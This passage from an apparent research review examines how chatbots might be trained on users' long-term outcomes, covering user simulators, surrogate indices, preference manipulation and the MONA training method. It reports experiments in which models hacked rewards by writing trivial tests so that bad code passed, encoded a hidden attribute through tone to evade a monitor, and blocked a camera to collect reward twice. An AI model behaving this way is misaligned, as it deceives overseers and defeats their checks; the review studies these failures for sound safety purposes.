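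Later work has tried to get ratings as well as replies from simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators trained on records of real conversations to produce a user's private thoughts and a rating at every turn. Training an assistant on these ratings worked as well as training it with a separate AI judge and needed less than half the computing. But the ratings represent what a user thinks at each turn, so a simulator that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce people's liking for flattery and finished solutions. Greater realism alone would therefore not solve the problem of delayed benefits.

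### Do simulated users behave like people?

All these methods depend on a model that plays a person, and the choice of model affects what an assistant learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a general model instructed to act as a user. Another had learned from real people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a writing study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator in 58.1%.

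The role-playing approach had looked successful during training. One assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its training simulator, but it scored only 72.9 with the simulator based on real messages. It had partly learned what scored well with that one training simulator. Using a larger role-playing model as the simulator did not produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

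These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose role-playing simulator did produce an assistant that people liked better. The two teams used different models and rewards, and it is unclear which difference mattered. Participants in Suh and colleagues' study chose the response they preferred at every turn, so even this test of simulators against real people relied on immediate feedback.

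Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people more directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

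The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave more information at the start than people did and complained less. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. GPT-5.1 also gave conversations higher ratings than people did for how human the assistant seemed and for willingness to use it again.

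More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators made some of its habits more human in a test on 50 tasks, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour also scored below the best general ones, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues think these small models had trouble following complicated instructions, so a simulator that suits open conversation may fail at a customer-service task. Their human participants were also playing roles, and people whose own flights were at stake might have been even less patient.

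Whether a customer buys is also difficult to simulate when they have more than one fixed requirement. *TRACER* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, about 51% of whom made a purchase. Depending on the model, general-purpose simulators bought in 5.8% to 79.7% of sessions. They predicted whether a particular customer would buy with 50–59% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 95% agreement in Liang and colleagues' check is therefore probably due in large part to the simplicity of their shop.

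Training against sycophancy needs simulated users who react realistically to disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had models write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of challenges and 27.1% of endorsements.

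Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was correct. When the assistant endorsed the belief Luna was supposed to hold, Luna often disputed it, and in 10 of 20 such conversations it corrected the user's own claim, which none of the real users did. If this habit extends to personal matters, it would hide the harm that flattery does. Suppose Luna played the woman, and the chatbot told her that her sister was simply selfish. The simulated woman might object that her sister has small children and a job, and then phone her. The real woman would be more likely to accept the flattery and send the angry message.

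Other recent models were better at distinguishing challenges from endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 did so about as well as people do, pushing back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, but it argued far too often. The comparison has weaknesses, since the challenged and endorsed users were different people with different questions, and AI models labelled the reactions. When Huang repeated the labelling with two other AI judges, one also found that being challenged rather than endorsed affected Luna's reactions less than those of real users, and the other found almost no difference between Luna and real users.

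Researchers can correct faults like these by comparing simulated messages with real ones, which exist in the millions. They have no comparable record of what happens after a conversation ends. To check a simulator of the woman's next twenty Sundays, they would need to know how things turned out for many people who had taken a chatbot's advice about their families. A developer who had that information could also use it to train the chatbot directly.

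## Can delayed outcomes in real lives be turned into a training signal?

The most direct way to find out how advice turned out is to wait and ask. A developer could vary a chatbot's responses at random, record how users were doing some weeks later, and train the chatbot to favor the kinds of responses that tended to precede good outcomes. Reinforcement learning can use a score that arrives weeks later. But each outcome is slow and expensive to collect, and it carries little information about any one response.

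Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has talked to a chatbot on twenty Sundays and read ten responses each time, and the sisters are now speaking again. One of the 200 responses may have made the difference, or several together, or the sister may simply have had a baby and stopped caring about the quarrel. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. The simplest method gives all 200 responses the same score and relies on data from other users to correct the mistakes, since helpful responses will precede good outcomes slightly more often than unhelpful ones. The smaller that difference is, the more users the method needs.

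### How many people it takes

For a trial that compares two versions of a chatbot, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power). Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The first three rows of the table use effects from the trials of advice and companionship.

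| Effect | d | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of flattery on satisfaction with other people | 0.2 | 390 |
| Two weeks without ChatGPT on loneliness | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| A month of emotional rather than political conversations on emotional health | 0.06 | 4,360 |
| One response, if 100 equal responses add up to 0.2 | 0.002 | 3.9 million |

In the first row, a developer would have to follow 780 people for three weeks to compare two versions once. Anthropic's raters made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in 2022, each within minutes.

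That contrast slightly understates the value of delayed outcomes, because a reward model does not need every comparison to be statistically reliable. At d = 0.2, the user of the better version has the better outcome in 56% of pairs, so one pair of users gives about as much information as one rater's choice between two responses that raters prefer 56 to 44. But a rater's choice is about a particular response to a particular request. From thousands of such choices, a reward model can learn that sympathy suits one request and correction suits another, whereas pairs of users show only which version was better overall.

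The last row of the table shows why developers could not realistically score individual responses by their effects on people's lives. They could instead study traits that recur across responses, such as agreement or warmth, and vary several independently in the same trial to estimate the average effect of each. Testing whether flattery affects recently bereaved users differently from users in a quarrel would take about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size, even if each group made up half the sample.

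Companies have run experiments on this scale when money was at stake. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the music service Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and played them different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

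### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Few developers will wait 21 months to choose between two versions. A common alternative is a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. Doctors use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and schools might use test scores as one for graduation.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that measures the early effects of a treatment, and the other follows different people for long enough to show how the same early measurements relate to the outcome. In the simplest case,

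predicted long-term effect = c1 × (effect on surrogate 1) + c2 × (effect on surrogate 2) + …

where the weights c1 and c2 come from the second set of data. If mathematics scores predict graduation better than reading scores do, an improvement in mathematics counts for more.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme of the 1980s, for which they had nine years of records. In Riverside, the programme encouraged people on welfare to take any job. It raised their employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, but the effect faded over time. To see whether they could have predicted the 6.4 points early, the researchers set aside Riverside's later records and learned the weights from 13,725 people in three other places. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

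| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far, in points | Prediction from the surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated the programme's benefit by more than 80%, while the index's estimate was almost exactly right. The index accounted for the fading effect because it was based on how much an early job had been worth in later years to people in the other three places. After only one quarter, however, its estimate was much too low.

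The method rests on three assumptions. First, the experiment must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogates (the surrogacy assumption), so that once someone's first six quarters are known, knowing whether she was in the programme does not change the forecast. Third, the surrogates and the outcome must be related in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a researcher who uses Mexican social security records to predict the long-term effects of a job-training experiment in Guatemala.

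With six quarters of data from the programme, the surrogacy assumption passed its test but the comparability assumption failed, though the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. Athey and colleagues could run these tests because they already had the nine-year results. Someone who had to predict those results could not have tested surrogacy. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data are consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so the index's precision comes largely from that assumption.

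Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of surrogates, short-term measures that have correctly predicted particular long-term outcomes. For chatbots, such a library would have to start with long trials. A developer might want to use contact with relatives after a month as a surrogate for close relationships five years later. Existing surveys could show how strongly contact predicts closeness, but they describe people who mostly wrote their own messages. If a chatbot writes a woman's messages to her sister, frequent contact may take so little effort that it no longer predicts closeness.

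A correlation in such surveys may also have a hidden cause. People with more free time may both see their families more and be happier, in which case increasing contact would do less good than the weight implies. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such hidden causes makes surrogates overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to correct for them.

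### When the early sign improves and the outcome gets worse

Statisticians call it the "surrogate paradox" when a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, even though the two normally rise and fall together. Suppose that, in general, each additional standard deviation of contact with relatives is associated with 0.5 standard deviations more closeness later. A new version of a chatbot increases contact, the surrogate, by 0.2 standard deviations, so the predicted gain in closeness is 0.1. But the new version increases contact by writing people's messages for them, which reduces closeness by 0.3 when relatives notice, so the net effect is a loss of 0.2.

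If such cases are rare, a developer who tests one new version is unlikely to encounter one. The risk grows when the developer tests many versions and picks the one that scores best on the surrogate. Suppose that one version in a hundred raises the surrogate in a way that harms the outcome, and that these versions raise it the most. A developer who picks the best of ten versions will then choose a harmful one about 10% of the time. The chance rises to 63% with a hundred versions and to over 99% with five hundred, and reinforcement learning tries far more responses than that.

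At a workshop on industry practice, reported in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), one participant gave a simpler example of what they called "metric gaming". In past experiments, users who were active after seven days were usually also active after sixty, so activity on day seven looks like a good surrogate for activity on day sixty. A team could raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but this might not affect activity on day sixty. The participants generally agreed that surrogates work only for experiments of the same kind as those that produced them, so a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for a change in ranking.

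Training against a surrogate can nevertheless work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for targeting customers. A rule that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue produced results similar to those of a rule based on actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power. A model that only chooses whom to target also has much less room to game the surrogate than one that can write any response in ordinary language.

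### What websites learned from longer experiments

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and advertisements people see, faced a similar problem before chatbots did. Their developers originally optimized for clicks, views and likes. Large platforms now run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most of them far too short to measure the long-term results the companies care about.

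The workshop's 26 experts, from 15 platforms and four universities, did not think that early results usually mislead. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers once looked for an experiment whose statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and could not find one. It is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term measure than the short-term version of the same measure.

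This counts against any general claim that immediate signals point the wrong way. But platforms usually compare the same quantity at two times, such as activity now and activity later, whereas a user's approval and her well-being are different quantities. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Many of the reversals that do occur involve content quality.

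| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | Most measures of activity up after a month | Overall activity down after two years |
| YouTube gave videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style a lower ranking | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

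Clickbait, like flattery, attracts people at once and may disappoint them later. The Facebook experiment shows that this reversal can take much longer to appear than four weeks, which is how long Kirk and colleagues followed users of warm chatbots.

Google's study of advertising is useful mainly for its design. Showing more advertisements brings in more clicks at first, but people may gradually learn to ignore them, which Google calls "ads blindness". This change is small, so seasonal variation and system updates can easily hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) solved this problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* by showing two groups different advertising for several months, then showing both groups the same advertising. Any difference in how often the groups clicked during the final period had to come from what people had learned earlier.

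A developer could test chatbots in the same way. Some people would use a flattering version for months while others used a candid one. Then everyone would switch to the same version, or to none, and any remaining differences between the groups would reflect lasting changes in the people. The Turkish mathematics exam used the same principle.

Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) traces changes in people's willingness to click on advertisements to the quality of those they had seen or clicked on before. Relevant advertisements with good landing pages made people more willing to click in future. The researchers used this to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, though they had few data points, each of which was a study that had usually taken about three months. Google changed how it ranks advertisements to give more weight to users' satisfaction, and over two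 years it cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half, with good results for both users and the business.

The long-term result Google measured was still a business result. The company could observe clicks, and users annoyed by bad advertisements clicked less, so its interests happened to coincide with theirs. Denton and colleagues argue that platforms mostly treat continued use as a sign of long-term satisfaction, although it can coexist with addiction or weaker relationships and even worsen them. They quote Jonathan Stray, who also took part in the workshop, and his colleagues, who write that most recommender systems remain fundamentally "myopic". Some platforms have tried to measure well-being by asking users directly, but Denton and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

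Retention is an even worse measure for assistants meant to make themselves unnecessary. A student who has learned to solve equations no longer needs a tutor, and a model rewarded for return visits would learn to avoid that result.

### Asking users again

The most detailed proposal for chatbots is a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested on eight people for two weeks. It sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, and asks the user to rate the conversation. It then monitors the user's Gmail account. If she opens an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension asks whether the advice influenced her and whether she would now change her rating.

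The extension recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found the change in trust statistically significant (p = 0.045), but they tested five aspects of the ratings. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would look this significant about 20% of the time. The repeated questions may also have affected the answers. One participant said the questions had drawn attention to how affirming the chatbot tended to be.

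An email is a reasonable trigger for a second rating when someone has booked a hotel, but a poor one after a family quarrel. The extension requires more than half of the different words across the email and the conversation to appear in both. If the woman's conversation contains 300 different words and her sister replies with 20, the overlap can't exceed 7%. If her sister never answers, no email arrives, so the worst outcome produces no second rating. A survey on a fixed date would reach the woman in both cases, though she could ignore it.

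Delayed ratings are not very expensive. Participants received $40 to $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 per pair of ratings. At that rate, collecting 44,000 pairs would take about 5,000 people two weeks and cost $200,000 to $500,000 in payments, plus the cost of running the study. A large developer could easily afford this, and could then train a reward model on the later ratings instead of the first ones. This signal would reflect two days of hindsight, which is enough to see the outcome for a repealed workplace policy but not for most friendships. It would still miss harms that users do not recognise, such as false beliefs.

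Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected ratings but did not train a model, and they do not claim that the later rating is the correct one. OpenAI did not explain in 2025 over what period it measures long-term usefulness or whether it uses those measurements in training. No large developer is publicly known to train a chat model on how users were doing weeks after a conversation.

Developers could use long trials to check early measures, which would take fewer resources than training on outcomes directly. The workshop's participants thought that even one or a few long experiments can show whether a surrogate is reliable. Learning the weights of a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. For five components and effects of d = 0.1, that would mean at least five trials with about 3,140 people each, or some 15,700 in total. That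 is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so the months of waiting and developers' willingness to wait are bigger obstacles than finding enough people.

### Privacy and missing people

A developer has to know what the outcomes were to learn from them. The browser extension recorded the websites people visited on their own computers, and asked permission to share the relevant part each time it requested a second rating. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual addresses. The participants were volunteers who mostly discussed homework, so other people might be less willing to share what they did after asking about a divorce or an illness.

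Tracking outcomes can also intrude on other people's privacy. A record of whether the woman made peace with her sister includes information about the sister, who may never have used the chatbot and has not agreed to take part. If the developer asks only the woman, it won't get her sister's account.

Refusals and dropouts can distort the results even when everyone who answers is honest. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many very active users and may leave out people who don't visit during the test. For a chatbot, the missing people could include some who no longer need it and some it has harmed. If the woman stops using the chatbot after the sisters make peace, a survey shown only inside the app will miss her but can still reach someone who keeps using it because their quarrel continues.

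## Should a model be trained to improve people's lives in the long run?

If a developer overcame these obstacles, it could learn how each user's year went after a piece of advice and train a chatbot to give the kinds of advice that good years tended to follow. This could still be dangerous, because the chatbot might get better reports by changing the people who give them.

### Changing what satisfies a person

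The woman who quarrelled with her sister could be content a year later because they had made peace, or because she had stopped caring whether they spoke. Suppose that advice aimed at peace leaves her content three times in ten, since its success depends partly on her sister, while telling her for months that she is better off alone leaves her content eight times in ten. Rewarding the chatbot for her contentment would then train it to estrange her from her sister. A better questionnaire would not expose the problem, because she really would be content.

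*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what follows when an AI system's actions can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, a system can either show Bob a conspiracy theory or leave him alone. Bob would now score each showing −100 and each time it leaves him alone 10. But a single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further showing 100. The table compares always leaving Bob alone with always showing him conspiracy theories. The last three columns differ only in which version of Bob does the scoring.

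| Steps | Left alone | Shown theories, scored by the original Bob | Shown theories, scored by Bob at each step | Shown theories, scored by the final Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 | 100 | 300 |

If the reward adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him raises the total from the third step on. If it uses only his final verdict, converting him raises the reward at once. Carroll and colleagues call the final verdict a "carte blanche" for influence because Bob's earlier views don't count. They see a similar weakness in ordinary RLHF, where a rater judges a response after it may have persuaded her. A longer horizon gives the system more time to change people and to earn reward from having changed them. It can also help, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, eventually annoy people, and a short horizon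 ends before they do.

Using the original Bob's scores would protect him, but the same rule would stop other people from changing their minds. If a man endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins therapy with a chatbot, a chatbot trained on his initial preferences would keep encouraging them. The rule also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, and he finds he hates the life.

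They also give another example with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the scores can give both answers, so somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

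Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that they rule out almost any action. The strictest lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the system would do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

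The objection is also stronger for some outcomes than others. A chatbot can make a student more satisfied with her algebra by lowering her expectations, but this won't raise her mark in an exam she takes alone. Narrow teaching can raise exam marks, but it is still much harder to raise them by changing what someone wants than it is to increase contentment or reduce regret that way.

### Incentives that nobody chose

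A developer can create an incentive to change people without setting a long-term reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender system whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. Driving people away raises the score only later, so a system trained only on immediate results normally doesn't learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and look for changes in training that reveal it.

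Their simplest test is a guessing game. In each round, a program guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, and its loss is the squared error, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses slightly more than 0.5 for one of them, which adds about 0.25 to its average loss, the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to guess. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test by continuing to guess zero. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring didn't change, but programs could now learn to accept a loss in one round to make the next one easier.

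In a simulated news service, selection of this kind produced earlier and larger shifts in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner among several copies of its environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Companies also select among models. A developer might train every version on immediate ratings alone, then release the one whose users are most satisfied after three months. If some versions happen to make people easier to please, this choice favours them, even though training never rewarded that effect. As with surrogates, the risk grows as the developer compares more versions.

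### Rewarding one step at a time

One way to limit the danger is to train the model to pursue only short-term goals and leave long-term judgment to someone else. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a training method that does this. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because each step may look harmless.

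Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow,

r1 + γ × r2 + γ² × r3 + …

where γ again discounts later rewards. MONA credits the action only with

r1 + a1

where a1 is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will prove. The overseer is a rater who makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training therefore looks one step ahead, while the overseer can look as far ahead as she is able.

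If a developer used ordinary reinforcement learning on the woman's ratings from all twenty Sundays, the chatbot could learn to discourage her from confiding in friends on the first Sunday because she would then appreciate the chatbot more by the tenth. With MONA, her rating on the tenth Sunday cannot reward anything the chatbot did on the first. The chatbot would learn to discourage her only if the overseer approved of that at the time or if she liked it immediately.

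Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. The model was rewarded when its code passed its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that bad code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When trained with MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

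In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion, and it almost never triggered the monitor. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

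The third environment was a simple grid game in which the agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. An agent trained with a longer optimization horizon learned to block the camera watching the hole so that it could push in a second box and collect the reward twice, but an agent trained with MONA's one-step horizon did not.

The drawback of MONA is that a model won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. A chatbot might discover that some odd question, asked early, helps families reconcile, but MONA would not reward asking it unless the overseer could see why it helps. In early 2025 the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

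MONA also doesn't prevent sycophancy, since a single response is enough to flatter someone. Hindsight feedback is meant to prevent this, but it can bring back hacks that take several steps. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan task with the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to that tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks good to the overseer, not on what it led to. But in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the answer that looked good was often a lie. Hindsight feedback reveals a false claim about a television, and MONA removes the reward for a scheme that unfolds over months, so a developer who uses only one of them still has the problem that the other addresses.

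MONA also goes back to relying on the overseer's foresight, which the trials of flattery and warmth suggest is weak for personal advice. Her estimates need not be perfect, though. In the grid game, training could still produce good behaviour with very noisy estimates, provided that it looked a few steps ahead instead of one.

Farquhar and colleagues would also allow overseers to commission whole studies, so long as the model's reward does not depend on what its own action led to. For example, a developer could run a long trial, learn that hints teach students more than full solutions do, and have overseers approve of hints. This uses evidence about outcomes without rewarding the model for changing any particular student. But if the developer keeps revising the overseers' instructions according to how satisfied people were under the previous ones, it will in effect be selecting for satisfaction,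 as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Whose verdict counts?

If overseers cannot foresee what will be good for the woman, it seems natural to ask her afterwards, because she will know what happened and it is her life. But her later approval may be unreliable, because the advice may have changed the values by which she judges it. This could happen even if she has her facts right, unlike the Claude users who kept their false beliefs and still approved.

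The philosopher L. A. Paul examines the most extreme cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that people cannot know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one, and that having one may change what they care about most. Someone deciding whether to become a parent therefore can't rely on her present preferences, because having a child may change them, or on her future preferences, because they depend on what she decides. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it, but becoming a vampire may have changed their preferences.

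Most conversations with a chatbot don't transform anyone, but a milder form of the difficulty arises if twenty Sundays change how much the woman values her sister. She may be just as grateful if the chatbot helps her distance herself from her sister as she would be if it helped them make peace. Asking her a year later would then show that the advice suited the person she had become, but not which advice was better for her.

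Writers on adaptive preferences have discussed a similar problem for decades. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster takes his title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to deprived people who say they are satisfied because they have stopped hoping for more. A government that relied on their reports would see no need to help them. A lonely man who says in a survey that he no longer wants friends because his chatbot is easier company might be in the same position.

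But someone who adjusts her wishes to what is possible may not be making a mistake. If the woman's sister is cruel, she may be wise to stop wanting her sister's approval. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many such preferences are rational, and he uses the person's own appraisal of them to tell the good ones from the bad. A developer could apply this idea by showing the woman how her attitude to her sister had changed and what the chatbot had said along the way, then asking whether she accepts having changed like that, rather than just whether she is satisfied. This would expose some manipulation, but not if the chatbot had also taught her to dismiss her doubts.

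People judge a teacher or a friend partly by whether the person they influenced is grateful, but also by whether they told the truth, gave reasons and left room for disagreement. These things are partly visible in the conversation, so a rater can judge them immediately, even though she cannot judge the consequences. The loan experiment shows the limit of such checks, because a monitor that looks for explicit statements can miss influence that works through tone.

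If the value of a life is more than the sum of its moments, as many people think, it is also unclear what the verdict should cover. J. David Velleman defends this view in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares two lives that each contain ten years of unhappy marriage followed by contentment. In one, the couple divorce and the person is happy with someone else. In the other, the couple work through their troubles and the marriage becomes a good one. Even if the years are equally pleasant in both lives, Velleman thinks the second life is better, because its bad years became the foundation of the later happiness instead of being wasted. In his view, later events can change what earlier ones contribute to the value of a life.

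If he is right, a developer that surveyed the woman every month and added up her answers would miss part of what matters. A hedonist could reply that the saved marriage seems better only because people imagine it brings extra satisfaction, such as pride in having saved it, and that a good survey would already have counted that satisfaction.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, but it can still be used if Velleman is right. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring a whole history can become an ordinary training problem if the system keeps a record of everything so far and receives a single reward at the end. This is impractical when the history is a person's life, because the developer gets only one score for decades of conversations, and gets it too late to help that person.

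### Who decides what is good for her?

A company that trains a chatbot to make people flourish has to decide what flourishing is, and its answer would affect millions of people who disagree about it. Some families would expect the woman to put her mother's care before everything else, and others would tell her to protect her peace of mind. Denton and colleagues, who favour longer horizons, acknowledge that standards of well-being vary and depend on culture. They don't want a single fixed conception of welfare to replace immediate preferences, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing and by which values.

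Sharma and colleagues raise the deeper objection that each person has to discover her values for herself, an idea they connect with the psychotherapy of Carl Rogers. An AI system that substitutes its value judgments for the user's therefore risks disempowering her, even if it is meant to help. On this view, a chatbot trained to make the woman more forgiving could harm her even if forgiveness made her happier.

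The best reply is that no training objective is neutral. Anderson and colleagues point out that the current objective already settles these questions by default, because it defines success as whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn and leaves effects on other people mostly invisible. Flattering the woman also implies a view of what she owes her sister. The important question is therefore whether users know what a chatbot is trained to optimize and can refuse that objective.

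Anderson and colleagues propose that developers keep their standard assistants and add at least one optional mode, open to everyone, that they optimize and evaluate for long-term well-being. The user would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge would do what she asks, a collaborator would think the problem through with her, and a coach would challenge her when it matters. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, referring to her goals or to evidence. She could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. The developer would publish what each mode is optimized for and check after every major update whether the assistant had become more inclined to agree with users.

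Suppose the woman chooses a coach and tells it that she wants to be on speaking terms with her sister by Christmas. On the fourth Sunday she asks for a furious message. The coach replies that the message would make her goal harder to reach and suggests waiting a day, but writes it if she insists. By the tenth Sunday it might point out that she keeps asking for reassurance and offer her a different role. This is much less paternalistic than a chatbot that has silently learned to make her forgiving, because she chose the goal and can see when the coach disagrees with her.

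The proposal does less to answer the objection about influence. Anderson and colleagues suggest training on comparisons of whole conversations, favouring those that end in less regret or greater clarity. A coach can reduce regret by giving better advice or by persuading people not to look back. The woman's stated goal is safer in this respect, because whether she and her sister are on speaking terms at Christmas is a matter of fact. The coach could still persuade her to abandon the goal, so the developer would need to record what she originally asked for.

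### Would people choose to be challenged?

Opting in can answer the charge of paternalism only for the users who opt in, and Anderson and colleagues offer no data on how many would. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, most participants preferred to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. But they had just enjoyed using it, and people often choose differently when they plan ahead. For example, they hire personal trainers and ask friends to stop them from calling a former partner.

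Such plans can conflict with what the person wants later. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she can overrule the assistant at once, it fails in the situation she wanted it for. If she can't, it enforces her old wish against her present one, and she has to live with the result. Anderson and colleagues side with the present Alice. A compromise would be to let her decide in advance how hard it should be to overrule the assistant, for instance by requiring a day's wait.

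The people who would gain most from a coaching mode may be the least likely to choose it. Someone who worries about flattery will probably opt in, but she already discounts it. A woman who is certain that her sister is a narcissist sees no need for coaching. A developer could therefore find that users of the coaching mode do well, while those most at risk stay with the old mode. To measure the benefit, the developer would have to offer the coaching mode to a random group of users and track the outcomes of everyone in that group, including those who decline.

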